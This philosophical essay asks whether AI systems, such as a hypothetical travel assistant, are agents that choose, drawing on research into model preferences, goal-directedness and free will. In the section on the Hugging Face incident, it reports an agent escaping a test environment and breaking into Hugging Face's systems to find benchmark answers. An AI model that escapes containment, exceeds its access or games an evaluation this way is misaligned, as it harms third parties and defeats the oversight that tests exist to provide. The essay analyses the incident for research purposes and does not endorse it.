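Most of the work is on preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 language models choose between them. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. A utility function fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices better in larger models. The team also looked for instrumental values, using 20 short scenarios in which two starting situations led to a good or bad ending with different probabilities. Larger models tended to value a starting situation according to where it was likely to lead, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic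 probabilities.

Those models, including GPT-4o, are no longer current. The results were striking at the time because many people assumed that language models only parroted opinions. But the results concern stated preferences, and later researchers have questioned whether even those are coherent.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test, and that the real test is whether preferences carry over to new cases. Someone who would choose a trip with a two-hour delay over staying at home should also choose the same trip with a one-hour delay. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should choose the ladder's outcome at least as often with each step up.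 Across 16 model configurations, this held without exception on only 59.5 per cent of the comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1 per cent.

This standard is severe because one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. A version's place on the ladder still helped to predict held-out choices, so the models were responding to what makes an outcome better. The models also ranked the versions of a single outcome correctly 97.3 per cent of the time. Ajayi and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against the idea that coherence simply grows with model size. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of three related models, scored 58.2 per cent with reasoning on, while the standard GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 per cent with reasoning off. Even these models have since been superseded.

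Researchers usually treat leftover cycles as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven open-weight models. They asked the models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Such cycles remained when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed, and they were too large for random noise to explain. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking.

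If that's right, a system that looks incoherent may be switching between sensible rankings. But conflicting values can't be the whole explanation, because the cycles also appeared for city populations, where there is a correct answer.

A travel assistant has a further problem because it usually has to guess its user's preferences. If it estimates that someone would pay €60 for a direct flight and €40 for a connecting one, it should also estimate that €20 would compensate them for taking the connecting flight instead. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates and concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarises them. An assistant might therefore make different bookings depending on which kind of estimate it used.

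A product built on such a model could still pass the instrumental test. Ajayi and colleagues found models least coherent on personal freedom and religion, where the texts they learn from disagree, and most coherent on human and animal life. A model with incoherent views on religion could be consistent about arrival times. The observer has to check whether the product is consistent across the options it actually faces.

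### From stated preferences to behaviour

It also matters whether preferences affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

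When the researchers instead added a plea to work hard, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models had room to improve. The stated preferences did not act as incentives. It therefore makes sense for someone testing a product to start with the goal in its instructions, because instructions did change how well the models worked.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models pursue a goal of this kind. MacDermott and colleagues' score mixes willingness with ability, so a clumsy mouse scores lower than a nimble one that wants the cheese no more. Everitt and colleagues try to separate them:

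goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with random errors. The researchers tested its measuring skills separately by having it estimate the height of a single block. Suppose stacking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skills should allow 18 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. The model gains 1.5 cm over random stacking out of a possible 3 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.5.

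"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models in spring 2025, all now superseded. Most scored below 1, the score for full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before building its towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

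The same comparison would be useful for a travel assistant. If it finds the strike when asked only to check for disruption, but doesn't look when booking a whole trip, it has the ability and isn't using it. But Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly. Skipping measurements could then be a suitable means to a goal the tester didn't propose.

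Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come closest to the full procedure. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of walls and open squares to reach a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves its difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference to the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. So the goal explains most of the behaviour, but something else, perhaps an association between keys and progress in games, explains some of it.

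They also tried to recover what the model "believed" by training a second, much smaller network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves were right according to this map. This fits the idea that many of its errors came from false beliefs and not from a failure to pursue the goal. It does not prove it, because some matches must be luck when there are only four possible moves, and altering the activity in single layers did not change what the model did.

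In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) propose a design in which beliefs and preferences are separate components that an observer can inspect directly. With today's language models, observers mostly have to infer both.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively from either behaviour or internal states. The observer does choose the boundary and the candidate goals, and different choices can give different scores. But once the observer has written down a prediction, they do not control whether the assistant books the train.

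### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the agent was working on a cybersecurity benchmark, a standard set of test problems. According to Fortune (2026), it was searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let it pass.

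People inferred the agent's goal by asking what its steps would help achieve. A wish to harm Hugging Face explains the break-in but not the search for test answers, whereas a goal of passing the benchmark explains both. OpenAI described the models as acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the incident, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

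That is a reasonable inference from a single episode, but it covers only the early steps of the procedure. An experimenter could go further in a sealed copy of the environment by moving the answers elsewhere or supplying them at the start. If the agent went wherever the answers were, and stayed put when it already had them, the evidence that it had the goal would be much stronger.

Critics say that describing AI systems as agents hides the people responsible. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour, and neglect the design of its environment and management's decisions, risk building the company's defence for it. *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'* (Salvaggio, 2026) draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's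 distinction between predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires (the intentional stance) and predicting it from what its makers designed it to do (the design stance). Salvaggio finds both stances useful but objects to companies relying on the intentional stance alone, because that shifts accountability from the designers to the machine.

These criticisms are compatible with the agent having had a goal. Human decisions explain why it had that task, those abilities and a way out, but they don't explain why it looked for test answers once it was out. The goal does explain this. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker, combines the two readings when he says that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

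Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, offer a more direct rival to explaining the behaviour by a goal. They describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their context has started and can't step back to question it. A story about a hacker who cracks the challenge would lead to much the same behaviour as a goal of passing the benchmark. To tell the two explanations apart, we need cases where the familiar plot and the goal would lead to different behaviour, such as Arghal and colleagues' useless key. In stories and games, people who find keys pick them up. GPT-OSS-20B picked up the key in about one run in six. In the rest it left the key alone, as we would expect if it were pursuing a goal.

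### Common errors

Everitt and colleagues tested models without the extra software that developers add to help with planning, so the models' scores don't apply to products built on the same models.

A system's statements about its goals are also unreliable. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries more than lives in others, although it might deny this if asked directly. Whether an assistant says that it has no goals or that it cares deeply about the user's meeting, the statement may reflect how its developer trained it to talk.

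Testing with only one wording can mislead because models react to details that shouldn't matter. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes coherence about the economic content of a choice from indifference to irrelevant features, and models can have the first without the second. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, chose between a short-term and a long-term option. When the time horizon was one to five years, the model picked almost entirely by position, and swapping the options changed its answer at least 94 per cent of the time. Someone who tested only one order could have mistaken this for a firm preference.

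A perfect score can also mislead. In the same experiments, Claude models chose correctly every time at those horizons, but they did so by following a simple rule of taking the short-term option whenever the horizon was under ten years. An observer who didn't test longer horizons would have missed this rule.

### Provisional verdicts on five systems

A thermostat isn't an agent in any useful sense, though it passes a careless version of the test. It seems sensitive to both beliefs and goals because it turns on the heating when the room cools and responds when someone raises the target temperature. But the rule "switch on below the target" predicts everything it does. Like the light switch, it would also keep sending the same signal if an electrician reversed the signal's effect.

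A chess engine passes the test within chess, because no short rule predicts its moves as well as the assumption that it wants to win. If an engineer reversed the way it scores positions, it would try to lose. But its agency is very narrow. As Archer and Suhendra put it, its goal is fixed in advance and every situation it will ever face is a legal position.

Recommenders, which decide what to show people on a shopping or video site, are the hardest to judge from outside. Many simply rank items by how likely the user is to click, and a fixed ranking rule explains that behavior well. MacDermott and colleagues raise the possibility that a recommender might be trying to influence what its users like. To test for this, someone would have to offer it an item that attracts few clicks today but changes the user's tastes so that they click more later. If the system regularly chose such items, and stopped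 when they no longer had that effect, there would be good evidence that it is an agent. Usually only the platform can run this experiment, so whether most recommenders are agents remains unknown, though they probably are not.

A chatbot without tools is a borderline case. Its options are replies, and the goal has to be something beyond the replies themselves, such as getting the user's spreadsheet to work. The chatbot passes the test for that goal, in that conversation, if it changes its advice when it learns that the user has an older version of the software, and again when it learns that the user wants speed more than accuracy. The evidence that chatbots have lasting goals of their own is much weaker, because the models' stated preferences had little effect on their work in Zhou and Ackerman's experiments.

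Tool-using agents have the strongest claim to agency of the five. They can pursue an outcome through several steps and change course when a step fails, and an observer can check the effects of some of their actions. A travel assistant that got all five cases in the table right, with each case worded in several ways, would be an agent in the basic sense for as long as it worked on the trip. If it booked the flight despite the serious strike, the observer should check whether its software had passed on the news before concluding that it had failed the test.

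## Whether the system chooses or is only usefully described as choosing

A sceptic can accept that a travel assistant got all five test cases right and still deny that it chose anything. On this view, "It picked the train because of the strike" is just a handy way to predict the machine's behaviour, much like saying that water wants to find its own level.

Daniel Dennett thought that whether a system is an agent depends only on whether it is useful to describe it as one. Taking his intentional stance means working out what a system should believe and want in its situation, then predicting that it will act on those beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* quotes his view that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system by definition.

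The best language models now do well by this standard. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games of Werewolf, in which players have hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. They asked 16 questions about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked roughly 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of answers correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. This finding is about which descriptions are useful. Smolin and Wilder set aside whether being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs.

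### Maier's demand for a true description

The philosopher John Maier (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will*, requires more than that it be useful to describe a system as choosing. He borrows decision theory's idea of a choice situation, in which an agent must choose among several options. A being has free will, in his fairly modest sense, if it encounters such situations and its choices in them take effect. It need not be conscious or morally responsible.

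Maier insists that the description of a system as choosing be true, not just useful. He gives a marionette as an example of a system for which it is only useful. We might predict a marionette's movements very well by supposing that it wants to reach the door and sees the chair in its way, but someone else is pulling the strings. He contrasts the marionette with a dolphin that can take several routes to the same place. Following the philosopher Helen Steward, he says that the route is up to the dolphin and that its choice settles which one it takes.

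Suppose a clerk secretly types all of a travel assistant's replies. The assistant would pass every case in the test, but the clerk, not the assistant, would be choosing between the flight and the train.

Maier accepts that a pocket calculator has no options, because its program already fixes what it will do. When someone types 4 + 4, it can only answer 8. Many people would extend this argument to all software, but Maier rejects it for AlphaZero, a Google system that plays chess and Go. Neural networks that have learned from data do much of AlphaZero's processing, and nothing in them resembles the calculator's simple procedure. If someone objects that AlphaZero is still a product of code, Maier replies that in so broad a sense people are probably programmed too, since our brains process information in ways we can't inspect. If we have options despite being programmed in this sense, AlphaZero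 should have them as well.

The comparison with brains is the stronger part of this reply, but it shows only that programming is no special obstacle to choice. Learning from data doesn't give a system options, because a network could learn to add and be no freer than the calculator. AlphaZero differs from the calculator because it compares moves by what they lead to. Maier's positive argument is that sophisticated AI appears to weigh several options and pick one, as dolphins and people do, and that we have no good reason to distrust this appearance. He admits that this isn't proof. A sceptic will say that a marionette can give the same appearance, so we need to know what the marionette lacks.

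### List's three conditions

Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, offers an answer in *Can AI systems have free will?* He sets three conditions for free will:

- Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different things it could do.
- Causal control: its own beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

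List also revises Dennett's view. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, rather than as the definition of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

List (2024) argues in *Decision theory presupposes free will* that the second condition is already part of decision theory, because the theory distinguishes what an agent can do from what it would be rational to do. Advising the assistant to book the flight is pointless if it can book nothing else, and the assistant cannot follow the advice if it can only book the train.

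He makes a similar argument about theories that only describe behaviour. Suppose someone takes the apple when offered an apple, a banana and a coconut, and takes the banana when offered a banana and a coconut. Economists look for preferences that explain such a record. If only one option is ever possible, the record has to mean something stranger, for example that only the apple was available in the first case and the person *falsely believed* all three fruits were. Nobody could then record a choice without first finding out what the person believed, although the method was meant to infer mental states from choices that anyone can observe.

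List argues that it would be circular to defend the record by counting something as an option if another person in the same situation would have taken it. Suppose Alice takes the apple and Bob the banana, which is meant to show that both fruits were available. If Alice could only have taken the apple and Bob only the banana, it is hard to say what made their situations the same, unless we already assume that they had the same options.

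Even if decision theory presupposes choice, the presupposition could be a convenient fiction. The economist Itzhak Gilboa calls free will an illusion that is essential to rational decision making. List replies that scientists don't treat other indispensable assumptions as illusions. Nobody observes gravity itself, but physicists believe in it because their best explanations depend on it. If our best explanations of behaviour depend on choices, we have the same provisional reason to believe that choices are real.

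This seems right about people, since nobody can explain an election by describing neurons. It is less clear for software. List declines to say that a chess computer makes free choices. He thinks we can explain its play equally well without mentioning options, by describing the machine as passing from each position to the next according to a fixed function, and the same goes for a thermostat.

The thermostat and the chess computer are not really alike. The thermostat's rule is short and mentions no goal, while the chess computer's function, "go to whichever available position scores highest", refers to options and a goal, and nobody could write it out as a list of positions. List acknowledges in a footnote that one might argue this way, and adds that we could ascribe free choice to an AI system so complex that other kinds of explanation were practically infeasible. But what is feasible depends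 on who is explaining, and a system shouldn't stop making choices because engineers have acquired better tools.

### Causal control

List's third condition does the most to separate the assistant from the marionette. He holds that a mental state is the "difference-making" cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true. His example is raising an arm to vote "yes" in a committee:

1. Without the intention to vote "yes", he would not have raised his arm.
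2. With that intention, in other similar circumstances, he would still have raised it.

For the travel assistant, the relevant state might be its judgement that the flight is the better way to reach the meeting. The first counterfactual is true if the assistant would not have booked the flight without that judgement. The second is true if, having made the same judgement, it would also have booked the flight on a website with a different layout.

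The two counterfactuals also explain why we don't have to attribute the booking entirely to the hardware. If one irrelevant digit in the computer's memory had been different, the memory would not have been in exactly the same state, but the assistant would still have booked the flight. So the first counterfactual is false of the exact memory state, which is too detailed to be what made the difference, but it may still be true of the judgement.

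A marionette has no internal state that passes the test. The puppeteer's intentions determine what it does, just as the clerk's intentions determine what the fake assistant does. A developer differs from a puppeteer because, although she made the assistant what it is, its judgement changes when a strike begins on Thursday without any change in her intentions.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm has objected that humans initiate, supervise and manage what such machines do, so the agency belongs to the collaboration between humans and machines. List compares a system waiting for a prompt to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant. The system makes choices while it is active. That seems a reasonable answer, since a human travel agent also waits for customers.

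Causal control is harder to establish in an actual assistant. If the assistant changes its booking after news of a strike, it may have made a judgement about the flight or relied on some cruder association. The most direct test is to alter only the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues tried this, but their model's moves stayed the same, so they did not show that the map they had reconstructed from its activity guided those moves.

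### How a deterministic program can have several possibilities

A deterministic program always does the same thing from the same machine state, which seems to leave it no alternatives. List argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. We can ask what could happen given the exact state of every circuit, or given the system's beliefs, goals and situation.

A toy version of the travel assistant shows the difference. Its machine state consists of its beliefs, its goals, and a counter that runs from 0 to 9 and has nothing to do with travel. The flight has an expected utility of 0.82 and the train 0.76. The program estimates these utilities from a few simulated journeys, and the counter determines which journeys it simulates. The flight gets the higher estimate for eight values of the counter, and the train for the other two.

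| Beliefs and goals | Counter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Get the user to the meeting by noon; original odds | 4 | Books the flight |
| Get the user to the meeting by noon; original odds | 7 | Books the train |

The two machine states realise the same agent-level state. Someone who knows the counter can say for certain what the program will do, while someone who knows only its beliefs and goals has to say that it could book either, though it will probably book the flight. Both descriptions are correct, but List thinks the second is the relevant one, because choosing is something an agent does and the description of the agent doesn't include the counter.

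This removes one objection to saying that the program chooses, but it doesn't show that the program does choose. The description "dice in a cup" fits many exact positions that lead to different throws, yet dice don't choose how they land. List accepts that coarse descriptions allow more than one outcome in systems of every kind, but dice fail his other two conditions.

A worse problem appears if we improve the program so that it calculates both scores exactly. All ten values of the counter then lead to the flight, so given its beliefs and goals there is only one thing it can do. The assistant had alternatives only while it was careless, which is an odd result for an account based on decision theory.

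List's account of Martin Luther suggests a solution. Luther is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when asked to take back his criticism of the Church. Dennett used the case to argue that a free choice doesn't need alternatives. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. By the same reasoning, the train is an option for the accurate assistant because only its own beliefs and goals rule it out, whereas it would not be an option if the railway's booking page were down.

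This is a weaker sense of "possible" than the one in the table, because it lets the assistant's beliefs and goals vary. It is also easier to test. If the assistant books the train once the user says that lateness hardly matters, then booking the train was already possible in this sense. Someone who thinks an agent chooses only if it could have acted differently with the same beliefs and desires will find this sense too weak. But that person should also doubt that people choose when they have an overwhelming reason to do one thing.

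In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz points out that ordinary deliberation ignores the causes of our choices. Jack needs to get to town and can take a £2 bus or hire a £2,000 limousine. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody concludes that he should hire it because he would then be rich. We treat each option as an intervention from outside and ask what would follow from it, even though we know that choices have causes. A travel assistant has to reason the same way. When it considers what would happen if it booked the train, it should not infer that there must be a strike. So even a deterministic system has to treat several options as open to compare them, although this does not make them open.

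### Random sampling

The random element in how language models pick their words need not give them a freedom that deterministic programs lack. Maier notes that most sophisticated AI systems are not deterministic in the computer scientist's sense, since the same input can produce different outputs. For example, if a language model gives "flight" a probability of 0.9 and "train" a probability of 0.1, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "flight" if the number is below 0.9 and "train" otherwise.

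The random draw adds very little. Computers typically generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a stored value, called a seed, which plays the same part as the counter in the toy program. A truly random source would make the outcome open at the level of the hardware as well, but it would give the assistant no more control over the outcome. List observes that the weather is hard to predict but has no free will, and that he still chooses to order a drink without alcohol even though his friends can predict he will.

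Sampling can even reduce control. If the random number is 0.95, the assistant books the train although its beliefs and goals favour the flight. It could be in the same state of mind ten times and book the flight only nine times, so the second counterfactual isn't reliably true. If the draws affect only the wording of its messages, and every run ends in the same booking, they don't reduce control.

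Maier's theory of options helps to explain why wording matters so little. *‘Options and Agency’ by John T. Maier* (Kikkert and Vetter, 2024) describes his view that a player can have the option of hitting a dartboard without having the option of hitting any particular point on it, because her control is not that fine. In the same way, an assistant can have the option of booking a flight without having the option of producing one exact sequence of words. Kikkert and Vetter object that this conflicts with Maier's principle that whatever an agent does was an option for it, since a dart always lands on some exact point. For a system that samples, it seems better to give up that principle, because a train ticket that resulted from one unlucky draw need not have been an option the assistant took.

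A developer can copy the assistant, including its random seed, run the copy in the same conditions and learn which ticket the original will buy. Nobody can do this with a person. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom List discusses, ties freedom to physical unpredictability, and by his standard the assistant would not be free. List distinguishes predicting an eclipse from the laws of motion from predicting that a friend will turn up for coffee because she agreed to. In List's view, only predictions of the first kind threaten free will, and only if they make explanations by beliefs and goals unnecessary. Running a copy lets the developer predict the booking, but to explain it she would still have to mention the strike and the meeting.

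### Whether language models have beliefs

Anandi Hattiangadi thinks language models have no beliefs or goals and only reproduce patterns in text. If she is right, they fail List's first condition, and the other two no longer matter. According to Facal, she also holds that behaving like an agent is no evidence of the capacities that make agency possible. She doubts that greater intelligence would bring agency. She thinks the more immediate danger is that people will treat these systems as agents and trust them too much.

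Conversation is weak evidence that a model makes choices. People often explain their choices in writing, so a model that has learned to continue human text will sound as if it makes choices even if it doesn't. But a model could learn to reproduce patterns in text by acquiring beliefs about what the text describes.

That possibility is central to *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023). Levinstein and Herrmann tested two existing methods for measuring a model's beliefs and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways, but they do not conclude that the models had no beliefs. In passages quoted in List's *Can AI systems have free will?*, they argue that beliefs might help a model to predict text, just as an accurate picture of the world helps a person to invest money or get from Prague to Toronto. Training may reward only good predictions, but states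 that function as beliefs could arise as a by-product. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual "space neurons" in language models that reliably encode where places are.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether an internal state is like a belief. Accuracy means that the state tends to match the facts, and coherence means that it fits logically with the system's other beliefs. Uniformity means that it works the same way across subjects, and use means that the system relies on it when producing its output. A pattern in the assistant's activity that tracked strikes perfectly but never affected a booking would meet the standard of accuracy and fail the standard of use.

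In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) say that methods of searching for such states inside models are too fragile, and that the search should be grounded in behaviour. This is sensible as long as behaviour isn't the only evidence, because the clerk in the back office would pass any purely behavioural test.

Part of the disagreement is about how much a belief involves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality people ascribe to them. The philosopher Grindrod argues that a model's words can refer to things because they depend on a mapping between its internal states and the world. The paper replies that even if this is correct, the model need not have any mental states. By contrast, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that the way people ordinarily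 describe language models gives us some reason to credit them with undemanding states such as beliefs and desires, though other evidence could defeat that reason. It advises much more caution about consciousness.

The instrumental test requires only the undemanding kind of belief, a state that represents how things are and guides what the system does. Smolin and Wilder's results make it fairly likely that the most capable models have such states, though they studied only questions with two possible answers. They also found that a model's beliefs changed considerably as it reasoned. It may therefore be more accurate to ascribe a belief about the strike to the assistant during one conversation than to the model that powers it.

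### Learning from consequences and acting for reasons

A system needs more than beliefs to be an agent. It also needs goals, and whether it has them may depend on how it learned. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples of correct answers. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and receives rewards. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents. Both methods teach a system to respond selectively to its inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning what they help to bring about.

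An assistant trained only to copy the records of human travel agents might switch a traveller to the train during a serious strike, and so might one trained with a reward for each on-time arrival. The first would switch because travel agents do, and the second because switching had worked. Butlin's distinction between them is helpful because they could behave identically on familiar trips but differ on a trip unlike any in the records. However, it doesn't sort today's products neatly, since developers commonly use both methods on the same model.

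Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that all systems that learn from rewards satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. He is willing to say that some can also act for reasons, if they use a model of their environment to work out where different actions would lead. A system that doesn't look ahead may just repeat whatever has earned rewards before.

By this standard, the travel assistant acts for a reason if it books the train because it has worked out that the flight will probably miss the meeting. Many assistants write out similar reasoning before they act, but that reasoning might have no effect on the booking. To test this, a researcher could change "the flight has a 30 per cent chance of missing the meeting" to "a 3 per cent chance", raise the stated chance of arriving on time to match, and let the assistant continue. If it then booked the flight,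 and did so across many trips, that would be good evidence that the written reasoning affects what it books.

### Coherence among goals

A system might have real internal goals, and reason well about how to reach each of them, yet still not be a single agent. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that accounts that identify goals from a system's internal representations fail to address this. Followers of Dennett ascribe goals to make sense of a whole pattern of behaviour, so the goals they ascribe have to fit together to some extent. Goals identified one at a time from internal representations may not fit together, so these accounts must add coherence as a separate requirement.

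Shea gives the example of a buffet. He wants food and also wants his friends' good opinion, so he doesn't gorge himself. To make progress on either goal, he has to weigh them against each other in a fairly stable way. Sacrificing his friends' opinion for food at one moment and doing the reverse shortly afterwards would be self-defeating.

A travel assistant could easily fail in this way. Suppose it represents two goals, saving money and saving time. At nine o'clock it pays €50 extra for a direct flight. At ten it pays a fee to cancel that flight and books the cheap connection, and at eleven it upgrades again. At each step it may calculate perfectly how to achieve the goal it currently ranks first, but the user pays for all three changes.

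Shea treats the mechanisms that prevent this as a separate dimension of agency. He adds that systems need them more as their ways of choosing and controlling behaviour become more complex, because one action can then undermine another in more ways. The requirement comes in degrees, since people are often incoherent too. Putting a fixed price on every hour saved would stop the assistant's expensive reversals, but Shea doesn't ask for anything so exact, and it would be enough if the assistant didn't keep undoing what it had done an hour earlier.

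## Options that cannot be ranked: choosing and optimising

An assistant that put a fixed price on every hour saved would stop reversing its bookings, but it would also rank every pair of flights, which people often can't do. Someone choosing between a cheap flight with a night in an airport and an expensive direct one may know all the facts, think hard and still find neither better. People make such choices anyway, and some philosophers conclude that choosing involves something optimisation leaves out.

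### Picking, choosing and maximising

In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. People choose when they take an alternative because they prefer it, and pick when they are indifferent between the alternatives but would rather have one of them than none. A shopper facing a shelf of identical soup tins picks, because she has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take one tin rather than another.

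Buridan's ass, the donkey of the old story, starved between two equally good haystacks because it had no reason to prefer either. A computer program can easily avoid this by drawing a random number or taking whichever option comes first in its list. In Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's terms, an optimiser chooses when one option scores highest and picks when several tie for the top, so their distinction is no argument against optimisers. The difficult cases are those where a person has no preference between two options but, unlike the shopper, isn't indifferent between them.

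The economist Amartya Sen made room for such cases. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option. It is maximal if no available option is better. If S is the set of available options:

- x is optimal if y ≼ x for every y in S.
- x is maximal if x ≺ y for no y in S.

The two definitions pick out the same options as long as the agent can rank every pair. Gray's lecture slides, *Optimization and Maximization*, give an example in which they differ. Someone prefers winning a larger sum of money to winning a smaller one, but cannot rank saving a human life against either. No option is at least as good as both the others, so none is optimal. Saving the life and winning the larger sum are both maximal, but winning the smaller sum is not.

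Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. He reads the story of Buridan's ass this way. If the donkey could not rank the haystacks, neither was optimal, but both were maximal because either was better than starving. Karni and Vierø quote a passage in which even von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem assumes a complete ranking, thought it might be more realistic to allow for options a person cannot rank.

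### The small-improvement argument

Scored out of ten for cheapness and then for comfort, the cheap flight, A, gets (8, 2) and the direct flight, B, gets (2, 8). An optimiser that weights the two values equally gives both flights a total of 5. If the airline then takes a few euros off the price of A, the improved flight, A+, scores (8.1, 2). Its total is 5.05, so the optimiser must prefer it to B. The traveller would certainly rather have A+ than A, but she may still find neither A+ nor B better than the other.

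The philosopher Ruth Chang argues from cases like this that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not exhaust the possibilities. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out her argument, which runs as follows for the flights:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, so they are not equally good.

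Chang concludes that A and B are on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. An optimiser can't reproduce the pattern by changing its weights, because any weights that make A and B tie also make A+ beat B, and all other weights rank one of A and B above the other.

Laitinen and Sahlgren explain in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that when two options are on a par, a minor improvement to one leaves them on a par, while a major improvement makes that option better. The traveller might take the cheap flight at once, for example, if it came with a free room at the airport hotel.

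Parity also isn't transitive. A can be on a par with B, and B with A+, even though A+ is better than A. This limits what an observer can infer from a choice. Goodman's Alice takes apple pie when she could have had lemon sorbet, and economists would normally conclude that she finds the pie at least as good. If the desserts are on a par, that conclusion is false.

### Ignorance, vagueness and incomparability

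*AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) gives three older alternatives to parity. The traveller may not know which flight is better, "better" may be vague, or the values may be impossible to compare.

Chang replies to the first that we can find neither option better even when we know everything relevant. Someone who has tasted both the pie and the sorbet, and cares only about which tastes better to her, may still find neither tastier, and adding whipped cream to the pie may not change that. This assumes that people can't be wrong about their own tastes, which is doubtful. Decision theory offers a better reply. A traveller whose best estimate is that cheapness and comfort matter equally should act on that estimate and take A+, just as the optimiser does. Her ignorance explains why she hesitates, but not why taking B would be just as reasonable.

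Vagueness is harder to dismiss. As Laitinen and Sahlgren recount, John Broome imagines a line of churches, from the most impressive to the least. Some are more impressive than Stonehenge and some are less, and in between is a zone where it is indeterminate whether a church is more impressive. A church slightly more impressive than one in that zone may still be in the zone. Likewise, there may be no fact about whether A+ is better than B, or about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

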